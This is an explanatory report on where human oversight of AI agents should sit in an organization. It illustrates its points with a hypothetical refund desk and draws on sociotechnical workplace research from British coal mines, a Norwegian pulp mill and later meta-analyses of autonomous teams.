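# Where human oversight of AI agents should sit in an organization

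## What does an organization decide when it places oversight of an AI agent?

Human oversight of an AI agent is the work people do to keep the agent's actions acceptable. They limit what it may do, check what it has done, settle the cases it cannot settle, and stop it when it goes wrong. An organization that deploys agents must decide who does this work. It could give the work to the employees whose daily tasks the agent has taken over, give it to a specialist unit at head office, or divide it between the two. Sociotechnical research, a school of workplace design that began in British coal mines around 1950, starts with the people nearest the work, on the principle that they should control problems as close as possible to where the problems arise. Some recent proposals for governing AI agents instead give sweeping powers to a committee.

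### Agents and how much work they do

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, with some freedom over how it reaches a goal. A tool connects the agent to another system, such as a customer database it can search or a payment service it can use to send money itself. A chatbot, by contrast, writes a reply and leaves a person to act on it.

An AI agent's freedom is a matter of degree. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space (the tools it may use and the transactions it may execute) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself when and how to act). These can vary independently. For example, an agent that can only read a calendar may be free to choose how it does so, while an agent with access to the company's bank account may have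 to follow a script line by line.

Workplace agents are usually semi-autonomous. Someone has limited the actions they can take, and at certain points they wait for a person or a person can intervene. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first, a person directs and approves every step. At the second, the agent needs approval before significant steps, and a person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though staff may audit its actions afterwards.

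Large companies have quickly expanded their use of AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their organizations were scaling agents beyond pilots, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22 percent.

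A more extreme case is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even the non-technical staff half their working week. Anthropic has rebuilt its work around agents, so few ordinary firms will be near that ratio yet. But no organization can review everything its agents do, so someone has to decide who reviews what.

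### A refund desk with four teams

Suppose a retailer has four regional customer service teams that all use the same AI agent to decide refunds, with the same model, instructions and connection to the payment system. The agent settles the requests it can and refers the rest to each team's single reviewer, who receives 8 cases an hour and spends 6 minutes on each.

That comes to 48 minutes of work in every hour, which leaves 12 minutes for anything else the retailer wants the reviewer to do, including checking any refunds the agent paid without asking.

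### Four powers inside one phrase

Overseeing the refund agent involves four powers that different people can hold, so the retailer's board has decided very little if it announces only that "humans oversee the refund agent".

*Setting permissions* means deciding, before the agent acts, which systems it can reach and how large a refund it may pay without asking. Writers disagree on whether this counts as oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it authorisation and reserves "oversight" for watching agents closely enough to understand them and intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, treat limits set in advance as a form of corrective control, provided that people revise them after seeing how the system behaves. This condition is sensible, because a refund limit that nobody has reviewed since launch is a product setting rather than oversight.

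*Review* is a person's examination of an agent's plan, action or output, before or after it takes effect. If the action cannot go ahead until a person approves it, the review is an approval gate. Review alone only informs the reviewer. A reviewer who finds that the agent misread the returns policy when issuing yesterday's refunds still needs the power to get the money back or to change the instruction that caused the mistake.

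*Escalation* means passing a case to someone with more knowledge or more authority. Technical designs tend to cover only authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as routing a decision to a higher-authority adjudicator (a person, a more authorized agent or an external workflow) while the agent waits for the answer. But a reviewer who cannot tell whether the manufacturer's warranty covers a cracked screen needs someone who knows warranties, who may well be a colleague of the same rank. If a firm escalates cases along the management chain, this one goes to a manager who knows no more than the reviewer.

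*Override* means stopping an agent, reversing what it did, or replacing its decision. An override can be as small as cancelling one refund, which affects one customer, or as large as switching the agent off for all four regions, which sends every request back to human staff at once.

These powers can sit with quite different people, even in a small setting. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, work through a constructed example of a hospital that uses an AI tool to find bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist overrides a wrong reading for one patient. Clinical safety officers look for patterns across many readings. A radiology governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends its use for the conditions where it fails. For the refund desk, the options look like this:

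| Power | What it settles | A local holder | A central holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What the agent may do unasked | Each team's manager sets a refund limit for the region | A platform team sets one limit for all regions |
| Review | Whether a given refund is right | The team's own reviewer | A shared review desk |
| Escalation | Who takes a case the reviewer cannot settle | The team's most experienced clerk, or its manager | A fraud or warranty specialist at head office |
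| Override | Who may stop the agent or reverse its decision | The reviewer cancels a refund; the manager switches the agent off for one region | The platform team switches it off everywhere |

Even if each of the four powers could sit in only two places, local or central, there would be sixteen possible arrangements. Debating "local or central oversight" as a single choice leaves out the fourteen that split the powers between the two.

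### What "local" and "central" mean

Local oversight comes from the people whose daily work the agent does or affects. Central oversight comes from a unit that serves many teams but takes no part in their daily work. These definitions are easy to apply to the refund desk, but the two kinds of oversight differ in several ways, and an argument that holds for one difference may fail for another.

When an organization places oversight of an AI agent, it decides how close the reviewer is to the work, what rank the reviewer holds, and how independent the reviewer is of the team's targets. If the agent handles refunds, a regional reviewer knows the customers, the couriers and the local habit of returning coats in April. Rank doesn't depend on distance. The team's manager outranks the regional reviewer and sits in the same room, while a clerk on a shared review desk may be hundreds of miles away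 and outrank nobody. If head office judges the regional team on how fast it clears refunds, both the reviewer and the manager have a reason to approve cases without proper scrutiny, and the distant clerk may have none.

Central oversight is not necessarily independent, though. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that when a company adopts agents, authority over decisions moves to whoever configures them, often through vendor defaults and the undocumented choices of individual engineers. It recommends that a board risk committee, an internal audit function or an outside assurance firm check that power, because otherwise the technology leaders who design and deploy the agents would be checking themselves. The framework is conceptual and has no field data behind it, but the argument also applies to the refund desk, since a platform team can be indifferent to the regions' targets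 and still have a strong motive to believe that the agent it built works well.

Finally, writing rules for an agent is different from deciding individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers companies a template charter for a governance function that may approve, set conditions on or refuse any deployment, and halt any system. Its council meets monthly by default, with extraordinary sessions for certain escalations. A council on that schedule can write a refund policy but meets too rarely to decide individual refunds the same day, and someone else must be able to stop the agent between meetings.

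The usual overseer closest to an agent is the user who sets it to work. In many current products the user is also the only overseer, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, regard this double role as a large part of the problem. The team and its manager are the next closest. Further away, a platform or security team runs the agent's software and controls its access, and a governance committee or the executives above it decide what the company may use agents for. IMDA sketches a similar allocation: leaders define permitted uses and escalation processes, product teams build and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams set baseline guardrails, and users follow the usage policies and report problems. The agency added case studies of organizations applying its guidance in May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance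 Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### In the loop and on the loop

An organization placing oversight of an AI agent decides both who holds a given power over the agent and whether work stops when that holder is absent. People usually discuss this decision by asking whether there is a "human in the loop". The phrase is very loose. As Baum and Laux point out, it covers both a worker labelling training data and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

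A causal test distinguishes a person *in* the loop from a person *on* the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and they are able to prevent, change or override them. The first arrangement is like a gate and the second like a switch. If the person reviewing refunds goes to lunch, the refunds pile up behind a gate, but with a switch they go out unwatched. The two can look almost the same on a screen, where "Approve this refund" is a gate and "this refund goes out in ten minutes unless you object" is a switch.

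Someone on the loop can also act at different times. Baum and Laux call the control synchronous when the person can step in before a decision takes effect, asynchronous when they review past decisions and correct future ones, and anticipatory when they set the limits beforehand. If the retailer holds all refunds overnight and someone checks them in the morning, the control is still synchronous, because no refund has been paid yet. The same person can be in the loop for one part of a process and on it for another. The refund reviewer is in the loop for the 8 cases an hour that the agent refers, and at best on the loop for the refunds it pays without asking.

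Requiring human approval before an agent acts slows work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. Users also seem to rely less on approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. Newer users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for new users. They were apparently still watching, but stepped in during the work instead of approving each action beforehand. These users were programmers supervising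 their own work, however, and a refund clerk may behave differently.

On Baum and Laux's account, human oversight in the full sense belongs on the loop. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, conclude that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. Routine is a real danger because of what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. IMDA, by contrast, builds its advice on human oversight around approval checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions. But it also wants organizations to audit regularly whether the approvals still work, which narrows the disagreement.

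If the reviewer who decides referred cases all day also holds that switch, the overseer is part of the refund process. Baum and Laux warn that the resulting familiarity can reduce the reviewer's critical distance. Where no second person is available on the spot, they suggest an independent overseer at a higher layer, who looks at aggregate patterns or compliance. Their scheme therefore points to combining oversight close to the work with oversight further from it.

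### When oversight counts as effective

A person can occupy any of these positions and achieve nothing. The working definition in Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, is meant to exclude such cases. It describes human oversight as a deliberate activity, often distributed across an organization, in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The aim is to "sufficiently" mitigate the risks of using the system for a specific task, though the definition doesn't specify how much mitigation is sufficient. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

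Effective oversight depends on whether the overseers can get the relevant information, notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly, and whether they have the authority, the skill and a workable way to act. The number of approvals a team clicks through is not evidence of any of this. Adding overseers does not automatically help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk of diffusion of responsibility between the two.

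They also distinguish three levels of ambition. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. Error detection is more demanding, because people have to spot bad decisions that the system made with no sign of trouble. The most demanding level is synergy, where people and the system together outperform either alone. The retailer has staffed its refund desk for handover, so the agent refers a case and a person picks it up. Each region has 12 minutes an hour for error detection.

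## What does sociotechnical research say about where control belongs?

The fullest argument for leaving error detection to the regional teams, and letting them act on what they find, began with research in British coal mines. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, founded in London three years earlier by psychiatrists and researchers, was looking for ways to raise industrial output without much new investment. Coal was Britain's main source of power, and the newly nationalized mines were doing badly. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Eric Trist (1981) recalls that absenteeism averaged 20 percent, men were leaving for factory jobs, and productivity was not keeping up with mechanization. Trist did much of this research himself, so his history is a participant's account.

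### How the miners reorganized

Before mechanization, small groups of miners worked independently, each responsible for the entire cycle of getting coal. Mechanized "longwall" mining broke up those groups. Managers put large numbers of men on one long coal face, gave each man a single task, and spread the cycle over three shifts. One shift got the coal out, and the other two prepared the face and moved the equipment. Nobody at the face was responsible for the whole cycle anymore. If one shift prepared the face badly, another shift ran into the problem, and a supervisor had to sort it out. Trist describes this outside supervision as coercive.

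Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found miners working in groups that swapped roles and shifts and ran their own affairs with very little supervision. They were mining a new seam, the Haighmoor, which better roof control had made it possible to work with shorter faces. The area's general manager had devised the technical scheme, but the men, with their union's backing, had proposed how to staff it. The groups had low absence, few accidents and high productivity, while the conventional areas of the same pit had all the industry's usual problems. The miners told the researchers that they had adapted this way of working from the days before mechanization.

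So the same industry, with modern equipment, could organize its work in more than one way. Researchers in the field call this "organizational choice". Louis Davis, an American engineer, later wanted to extend this choice to the equipment itself. According to STS Roundtable's *Renewal of the Conceptual Foundation for STS Design (STSD)*, he thought technology designers should have to provide at least two ways of doing something.

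The regional board in charge of the pit refused to let the research continue. By Trist's account, its members feared the change in power that more autonomous groups would bring. They also objected that such groups might succeed on Haighmoor's short faces but could never run a longwall.

### The Durham comparison

In north-west Durham the researchers found groups of 40 to 50 miners running the ordinary three-shift longwall cycle themselves. The men shared out the jobs, alternated the shifts as they thought best, and devised a pay system that seemed fair to them. Local people called this "composite" working. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared it with conventional working on ordinary production faces with similar geology and technology.

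McLennan's *British Coal Industries* compares two of these longwalls. On the conventional longwall, each shift had specified duties, each man had a specialized role, each task was paid separately, and managers coordinated the cycle. On the composite longwall, each shift was responsible for continuing the work from wherever the last one had left it. Each man had several skills, and the men shared a common paynote.

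Trist reports that the composite face produced 25 percent more coal, at lower cost, than a comparison face with the same conditions, equipment and kind of workforce. Accidents, sickness and absence were half as high. Only one man left the composite faces in two years.

These differences are large, and the National Coal Board did not dispute them when it received the results in 1958. But they come from a handful of faces, and the researchers already expected the composite form to do better. The 25 percent also can't be attributed to local control alone, because the composite miners had different pay, broader skills and more varied jobs as well as more control, and all of these could have raised output. Later researchers had to look for ways to separate these effects.

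### Joint optimization

The Tavistock researchers concluded that a workplace is a *sociotechnical system*, made up of people and equipment, and that its results depend on how well the two fit each other. Fred Emery, who worked with Trist, turned this into a design rule called joint optimization, which means designing the technology and the organization of the people together, without perfecting either at the other's expense. Equipment follows the laws of natural science and people have purposes of their own, but the work requires both. Trist concludes from this that optimizing either one alone makes the whole perform below its best.

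Better technology can make things worse. Engelstad (1969), in *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control*, blames designers' habit of looking for the best technical solution and assuming that people will cope with whatever tasks and irregularities it leaves them. The system is then only as reliable as its weakest link, which may be an overloaded person.

Suppose the platform team makes the refund desk's agent more accurate by having it refer every doubtful request, and referrals rise from 8 an hour to 12. The agent now makes fewer wrong decisions on its own, which is a technical improvement. But each regional reviewer now has 72 minutes of work every hour. Two cases an hour go undecided, or 16 over an eight-hour day, so customers wait longer. Reviewers also lose the 12 minutes an hour they had for checking refunds that the agent paid without asking, so nobody looks for the remaining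 errors.

Joint optimization has critics within the field. De Sitter, den Hertog and Dankbaar (1997), in *From Complex Organizations with Simple Jobs to Simple Organizations with Complex Jobs*, argue that purely social and purely technical systems don't exist, so there aren't two separate systems to balance. The refund desk supports their point, since the agent's threshold for referring a case is both a software setting and a decision about someone's workload. They propose redesigning the structure of the whole organization. Firms in a complicated environment often add staff departments and reporting systems but keep the basic jobs narrow. De Sitter and colleagues would instead give people larger, self-contained tasks, which leaves less for staff departments to coordinate. They disagree with other sociotechnical designers about how to describe a workplace, but agree that control should move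 towards the work.

### Autonomous groups and their supervisors

An autonomous work group is a team that runs a whole task and regulates its own work within agreed limits. Trist explains its advantage with an idea from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Any work process drifts from its plan, and a group performs better the more of the important deviations it can control. A group can usually control more of them than the same people could if each answered separately to an outside supervisor, because its members can warn each other, swap tasks and deal with problems that no single job description covers.

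This works only if the members can do more than one job. Every organization needs some spare capacity for the unexpected, and Emery distinguished two ways of getting it. With *redundancy of parts*, the organization makes each job so simple that it can replace the worker cheaply and train the replacement quickly. With *redundancy of functions*, each person has more skills than the day's work requires. A retailer relying on redundancy of parts would script the refund reviewer's job so tightly that a temp could take it over within hours. With redundancy of functions, several clerks on the team could review refunds, trace parcels and recognize a doctored receipt, and they would move to whichever job had a backlog. The extra training costs more and helps mainly when something unusual happens.

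Sociotechnical writers use the term boundary management for the role of a supervisor who no longer directs each person's work. The supervisor secures the group's resources, agrees its limits and handles its relations with the rest of the organization, while the group manages the work inside those limits. The Standard Motor Company in Coventry ran this way in the early 1950s. According to Trist's summary of a study by Seymour Melman, it had 12,000 workers and only 70 foremen, or about 170 workers per foreman. Large gangs of workers decided who did which job and negotiated a bonus based on their output. The foremen controlled the boundaries of the work rather than the people. Strong unions also largely controlled how the shop floor worked, so the arrangement was not simply a management technique.

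At the Hunsfos pulp and paper mill in southern Norway, by contrast, supervisors did the troubleshooting themselves. The mill had created the post of shift foreman to deal with growing irregularities after it changed its chemical process, and it recruited the foremen from its best operators. Engelstad, who led a research team there from 1964, found the foremen constantly on the move, doing the unpredictable jobs that the operators regarded as outside their own strictly defined work. Every job that a foreman took over left the operators with less to learn and more dependent on the foreman next time. Managers, meanwhile, were filling in for the foremen. A refund manager who personally settles every awkward case would create the same dependence.

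### Cherns's principles

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, condensed the research into nine design principles in a 1976 article and revised them in 1987. Mumford's *Socio-technical design* sets out the original list. Several of the principles are about who should oversee work.

The central sociotechnical principle concerns variances, which are deviations from what a work process should produce or how it should run, such as a batch of dirty pulp or a refund on an item the customer never returned. (In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026), the word instead refers to offering users several options to choose from.) Cherns's rule is to eliminate variances where possible and to control the rest as near as possible to their point of origin. In Mumford's wording, the group that experiences the problem should solve it, instead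 of another group such as supervision.

Cherns defended his principles on grounds of efficiency and reliability rather than morality, according to a summary of his article, *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*. People close to the origin of a variance can see it early, know the circumstances, and can often correct it before anyone builds on it. If they have to report it up the hierarchy instead, the problem keeps growing while they wait for a response. The case for controlling variances at their source is therefore a claim about performance, which evidence can support or undermine. Many others in the movement also wanted democracy at work for its own sake, which is a separate argument.

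A separate inspection department violates this principle. Its inspectors find a defect after the work has left the people who produced it, and then have to report it back to another department. By then the producers may have repeated the mistake many times. They also learn less from it because someone else is responsible for finding it. Cherns therefore wanted people to inspect their own work where possible. His argument is strong when the purpose of inspection is to correct the process quickly, but weaker when outsiders have to trust the result. American airlines, for example, must keep the inspectors who check airworthiness organizationally independent of the technicians who do the repairs.

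*Minimal critical specification* means that designers should specify what is essential and nothing more. In practice, this often means giving a group clear objectives and letting it decide how to meet them. When conditions change, the people on the spot can't adapt anything the designers fixed in advance. The retailer's head office might fix the largest refund a region can pay and the rules on fraud, but let each team decide which of the agent's refunds to check and when. People tend to forget that designers must still specify the essentials, because a team can't make use of its freedom if it doesn't know its refund limit.

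Cherns also held that information should go first to the people who will act on it. Bureaucratic firms tend to collect figures on a group's performance and send them to management, so the group hears about its own mistakes late or not at all. Engelstad found a clear example at Hunsfos. About an hour after a new batch of pulp began passing through the screens, laboratory workers prepared test sheets showing how clean it was. The screener had the skill to read these sheets and the controls to adjust the process while the batch was still running. But the laboratory sent the sheets to the foreman, who was often away from his office, and to supervisors in other departments.

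Under the principle of *boundary location*, the boundaries between groups should fall at natural breaks in the work and should not stop people sharing what they know. A boundary in the wrong place separates the people who cause a variance from those who discover it, as happened between the longwall shifts. Hunsfos had a similar difficulty because each boiler took 16 hours from filling to emptying, so batches passed from one shift to the next. Engelstad's team concluded that the group responsible for the process had to extend across shifts.

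Finally, authority should match responsibility. This principle was not among Cherns's original nine, but a Japanese history of the principles, *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義* (森田 [Morita], 2007), lists it as "Power and Authority". Under this principle, people who need equipment, materials or other resources to meet their responsibilities should have the authority to command them, and should in return answer for using them economically. A refund reviewer who must answer for wrong payments but has no power to recall them has responsibility without authority. Mumford also describes groups that have the authority to decide but lack the means, for example because they have no information system to show them what is happening. She calls groups "self-managing" only if they have both the authority and the knowledge.

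### Nine steps for analyzing a work system

Applying these principles to a real workplace means finding out where its variances begin and who can do anything about them. The standard method grew out of the Hunsfos project, where workers, technicians and supervisors joined in diagnosing their own department. As Trist sets it out, the analysts:

1. Scan the main technical and social features of the department or plant.
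2. Identify each operation that changes the material or product, whether people or machines carry it out.
3. Find the key variances and work out how they affect one another.
4. Draw up a table of variance control, which records how far the workers, supervisors and managers control those variances.
5. Ask the people involved how they see their roles, what else the roles could include, and what constrains them.
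6. Examine the neighboring systems that support the work, such as maintenance.
7. Examine the suppliers and the users of what the department produces.
8. Consider how the company's policies and development plans affect all of this.
9. Return to earlier steps as needed, and finish with proposals for redesign.

Most of the work is finding the key variances and drawing up the table. A variance is *key* if it significantly affects both the quantity or quality of production and the operating or social costs. Both conditions matter because any process deviates from its plan in hundreds of small ways, too many to assign an owner to each.

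Variances also cause other variances. To trace these links at Hunsfos, Engelstad and the mill's own technologists drew up a matrix showing how the material's characteristics at different stages depended on each other. The matrix showed where a variance arose and where, further down the line, someone could notice it, report it or act on it. Closely linked variances belonged under one organizational unit. The researchers chose the chemical pulp department for their experiment partly because the paper mill could only make lower-grade, cheaper paper when the pulp operators did not deal with irregularities in the timber.

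The table of variance control then adds the people. It also shows which variances enter the department from outside and which the department passes on to others. Engelstad's description of the mill before the redesign is detailed enough to fill in part of such a table. Lignin, in the last row, binds wood fibers together.

| Variance | Where it began | How people could notice it | Who could act on it |
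|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven timber | In the forest and in storage | Nobody measured the quality of the chips going in | The pulp operators, or failing them the paper mill, by downgrading the paper |
| Sticky resin | In the fir that the mill used as raw material | It built up on the screens and bleaching equipment | Cleaners from other areas, once the foreman called them |
| Impurities left in the pulp | In screening | Test sheets, about an hour into the batch | The screener, but the sheets went to the foreman |
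| Lignin left in the fibers | In boiling | Laboratory measurements | The boilermen, then the bleachers |

The problem in each row needs a different remedy. The screener needed information. The operators dealing with resin needed help that they could call in themselves. The uneven timber came from outside the department, so even full autonomy would not have let the operators control the problem at its source. The closest they could get was to catch it on arrival, which required someone to measure the chips.

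Many workers could act on the lignin, but each looked after only one stage. Boiling dissolves most of the lignin and bleaching removes much of what remains, so the best setting for one stage depends on the other. The rigid separation of jobs gave the men little reason to share what they knew. One boilerman had discovered long before that a particular boiler was especially good for a certain kind of wood, and had kept it to himself.

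### What changed at the mill

The redesign was meant to make the operators jointly responsible for the whole department. The plan was to train them as far as possible for every task, assign them a repairman for small breakdowns, put a telephone in each section, and set up an information center on the shop floor. From January 1966 the mill also paid a group bonus for the quality of the pulp.

The boilermen went from overcooking the wood, relative to the official standard, to undercooking it, and the bleachers went from underbleaching to overbleaching. The only explanation Engelstad could find was that the men had started optimizing the department's result instead of their own stages. Contacts between operators rose from 26 to 44 a shift. The operators made 53 suggestions at meetings in 1966, while the company's suggestion scheme had been getting about one a year from the department. Average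 weekly quality bonuses rose 45 percent between the first and second half-years, then settled at 24 percent above the starting level.

As at Durham, several things changed at once, and a new bonus for quality might have improved quality by itself. When an engineer asked Engelstad how he had avoided the Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they are getting attention, he answered that he had done nothing to avoid it and would like to make it permanent. The cause of the improvement is therefore uncertain. Attention alone is less likely to explain the change in how the men divided the lignin between boiling and bleaching, because that change required them to understand each other's work.

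The method also suits some kinds of work better than others. Trist notes that its designers tailored it to continuous process industries, where material goes through the same stages in the same order, and that a variant for offices came later. Calvin Pava, one of his students, argued in the 1980s that much professional work has no such sequence, because people pursue several lines at once and double back. According to STS Roundtable, he saw this as an obstacle to conventional sociotechnical design. Deciding a refund is closer to the work of the pulp mill, since a request leads to a policy check and then a payment. An agent that plans its own route through a task may be harder to chart.

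### How much autonomy the researchers had in mind

None of these researchers proposed giving groups full control over themselves. Trist writes that no group in any organization "can be completely autonomous", and that a group's autonomy is always conditional or partial. Different decisions can also be made at different levels. At an Alcan aluminum plant in Arvida, Quebec, groups of six regulated their own work during a shift. The division's much larger workforce decided whether to try autonomous groups and how those groups should govern themselves.

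Engelstad also recommends bringing information and decisions to the lowest level that has the necessary skill and responsibility, which in some cases will be above the bottom. He accepts that specialization and centralization have benefits, but wants firms to weigh them against the delays, garbled messages and lost motivation they cause. A group should take on more responsibility only if it can control the critical variances, and only if the foremen and managers change their own jobs to support it.

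Managers also have to tell the group what they want in terms it can use. In the summer of 1966 the managers at Hunsfos became worried about the cost of materials, but the operators carried on as before. Nobody had translated the new goal into anything the operators could act on, whereas they could see from the bonus every week how they were doing on quality.

Distance also makes self-regulation harder. At Volvo's plant in Kalmar, Sweden, groups each assembled an entire car. Mumford concludes from the plant that self-managing groups separated by space and time have more trouble coordinating their work than a bureaucracy would, and that they need excellent information systems to make up for it. The retailer's four refund teams are in that position. They work in different regions, and they all depend on an agent whose instructions none of them wrote.

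## Does giving control to the people closest to the work improve results?

Cherns argued that controlling variances at their source works better. If so, it should raise output or reduce errors or downtime. Many companies have acted on the idea. In a chapter of Cooper and Robertson's *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2004), Toby Wall, Stephen Wood and Desmond Leach cite a survey of 564 British manufacturers. About 72 percent had moved decisions down to employees to at least some degree, and 23 percent had done so extensively. In a follow-up four years later, the share doing so extensively had nearly doubled.

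That doesn't prove much, because companies had earlier adopted the opposite approach, Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which gave workers narrow jobs and left decisions to managers. Wall and his co-authors accept that it raised productivity immediately. Better evidence comes from workplaces where researchers could compare results before and after a change in who had control.

### Machine operators who took over from the engineers

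The closest industrial parallel to overseeing an AI agent is tending a computer-controlled machine, where a person watches the machine work and responds when something goes wrong. *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* (Wall, Corbett and colleagues, 1990) distinguishes two ways of organizing this job. Under *specialist control*, operators only run and monitor the machine, and engineers or other specialists handle its problems. Under *operator control*, the operators handle most of the problems themselves. Specialist control was more common at the time.

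The researchers followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines as control moved from specialists to the operators. Downtime, the time a machine stands idle because of a fault, fell after the change, especially on the "high-variance" systems, which gave the most trouble. The operators also found the work itself more satisfying and felt less pressure, although they had more to do. Waiting beside a stopped machine for an engineer may be more stressful than trying to fix it.

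The benefit was greatest on the troublesome machines, as we would expect if the operators were handling faults better. When a machine rarely fails, its operator has few chances to improve on the engineer. The researchers' attention, which made the results at Hunsfos hard to interpret, might have made the machine operators keener too, but it doesn't readily explain the difference between the machines.

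A refund reviewer who is only allowed to watch the agent and report its mistakes to the platform team works under specialist control. The parallel is imperfect because all four of the retailer's regions share one refund agent, whereas the assembly machines were stand-alone, so an operator could adjust one without affecting the others.

### Shorter stoppages or fewer of them

Operators could have reduced downtime in two ways. They were already at the machine, so they could start on a fault at once instead of waiting for an engineer. Or they could have learned to prevent faults. The total doesn't reveal which of these happened, because it is a product of two numbers:

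Total downtime = number of stoppages × average length of a stoppage

Suppose a machine stops 10 times a week for 30 minutes each time, losing 300 minutes. Operators could cut the loss to 150 minutes either by reducing the average stoppage to 15 minutes or by preventing 5 of the stoppages.

Paul Jackson and Toby Wall (1991) looked separately at how long stoppages lasted and how many there were. If operator control worked by cutting out the wait, each stoppage should get shorter while the number stayed the same, whereas if it worked through skill, there should be fewer stoppages. The results clearly supported the skill explanation. Operators were preventing faults, partly with knowledge they already had and partly with knowledge they gained after the change.

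A company that only wants shorter waits can leave control with its specialists and hire more of them, or move their desks closer to the machines. Preventing faults is harder to achieve that way. Parker (1994), in *Towards a new approach to job design research within modern manufacturing*, draws on the idea of a "learning link" between the people who detect variances and the people who control them. An operator who sees a fault and deals with it learns which actions lead to which results. If an engineer deals with it instead, the operator may learn only that the machine is running again, and the engineer may never find out what it was doing just before it stopped.

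Parker also retells a case in which managers broke this link. Three employees worked as a team, and each of them both programmed and operated an automated machining system. For administrative reasons, a new personnel manager then made each of them choose between being "staff" or "shopfloor". The one who chose staff took over most of the programming, and the other two concentrated on the tooling. One of those two could still spot problems with the programs but no longer saw them as his to fix. He said that if he walked past the machine and thought its program ran too slowly, he might tell the programmer, or he might just decide that the programmer had made a mess of it and "let it go".

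Parker's own field studies suggest that this change of attitude is fairly general. One company introduced a continuous improvement program without giving its operators more control, and their view of what their job included did not change. Where companies did increase autonomy, operators came to see more kinds of problems as their own. Operators with this broader view also got better ratings from their supervisors and higher scores for skill. Supervisors' ratings are a less objective measure than downtime, since supervisors may simply like employees who take an interest.

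### Happier groups that performed no better

Four years before the machine study, Wall, Kemp, Jackson and Clegg reported a much less encouraging result in *Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups* (1986). In their long-term field experiment, a manufacturer organized its shop floor into autonomous groups. The employees became more satisfied with the work itself, but the groups did not perform better. The company saved money because it no longer needed the supervisors, but labor turnover rose.

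Saving supervisors' pay doesn't show that a group controls variances better than its supervisor did. If the retailer handed refund oversight to its clerks and abolished the team managers' jobs, its costs would fall in the first month even if the clerks caught no more of the agent's errors than were caught before. Higher turnover would then reduce the saving. It would also weaken the groups, because each experienced clerk who leaves takes a range of skills with them.

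Morgeson et al. count this experiment among the mixed results in a literature that also contains clearly positive and clearly negative ones. They conclude that the success of semi-autonomous teams depends on other factors, which organizations should consider before they redesign anything, because managers who give teams more autonomy give up some control. The next step is to look for these factors across many studies.

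### Pooled results

The meta-analysis *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (Beekun, 1989) statistically combined the results of 17 studies of sociotechnical redesign. Productivity rose more where companies had set up autonomous groups than where the groups were semi-autonomous or not autonomous. It also rose more where the redesign included extra pay incentives, and more outside the United States than inside it.

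Beekun also found that when a company changed its technology as part of the redesign, productivity rose less and "escape behavior" such as absence fell less. A retailer that introduces an AI refund agent and reorganizes the oversight of refunds in the same quarter is combining new technology with a redesign in this way. The reason for the smaller gains is unclear. People may have had too much to learn at once, or early problems with the equipment may have hidden the benefits of the new organization. Each of these comparisons rests on a small number of cases, because there were only 17 studies to divide up in several ways.

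Beekun also tested for the Hawthorne effect, which should fade as a redesign's novelty wears off. He found a curved relationship between how long a redesign had been running and its effect on productivity, and the curve's shape led him to reject the idea that the gains were temporary.

Three decades later, a much larger meta-analysis, *Putting the Team in the Driver's Seat* (Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez‐Mulé, 2022), pooled 415 results from 69 studies of about 6,035 teams. Teams with more autonomy tended to do better at both task-focused functioning (roughly, how well a team organizes its work) and relationship-focused functioning (roughly, how well its members get on). Autonomy was linked to better performance and attitudes through both kinds of functioning.

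Routine work weakened the link between autonomy and task-focused functioning, and so weakened autonomy's eventual effect on performance and attitudes. It didn't change how autonomy affected relationships. A team with much freedom over very routine work may therefore get along better without getting much more done. Wall and his colleagues found something similar in 1986, although the meta-analysis can't establish that routine work was the cause there.

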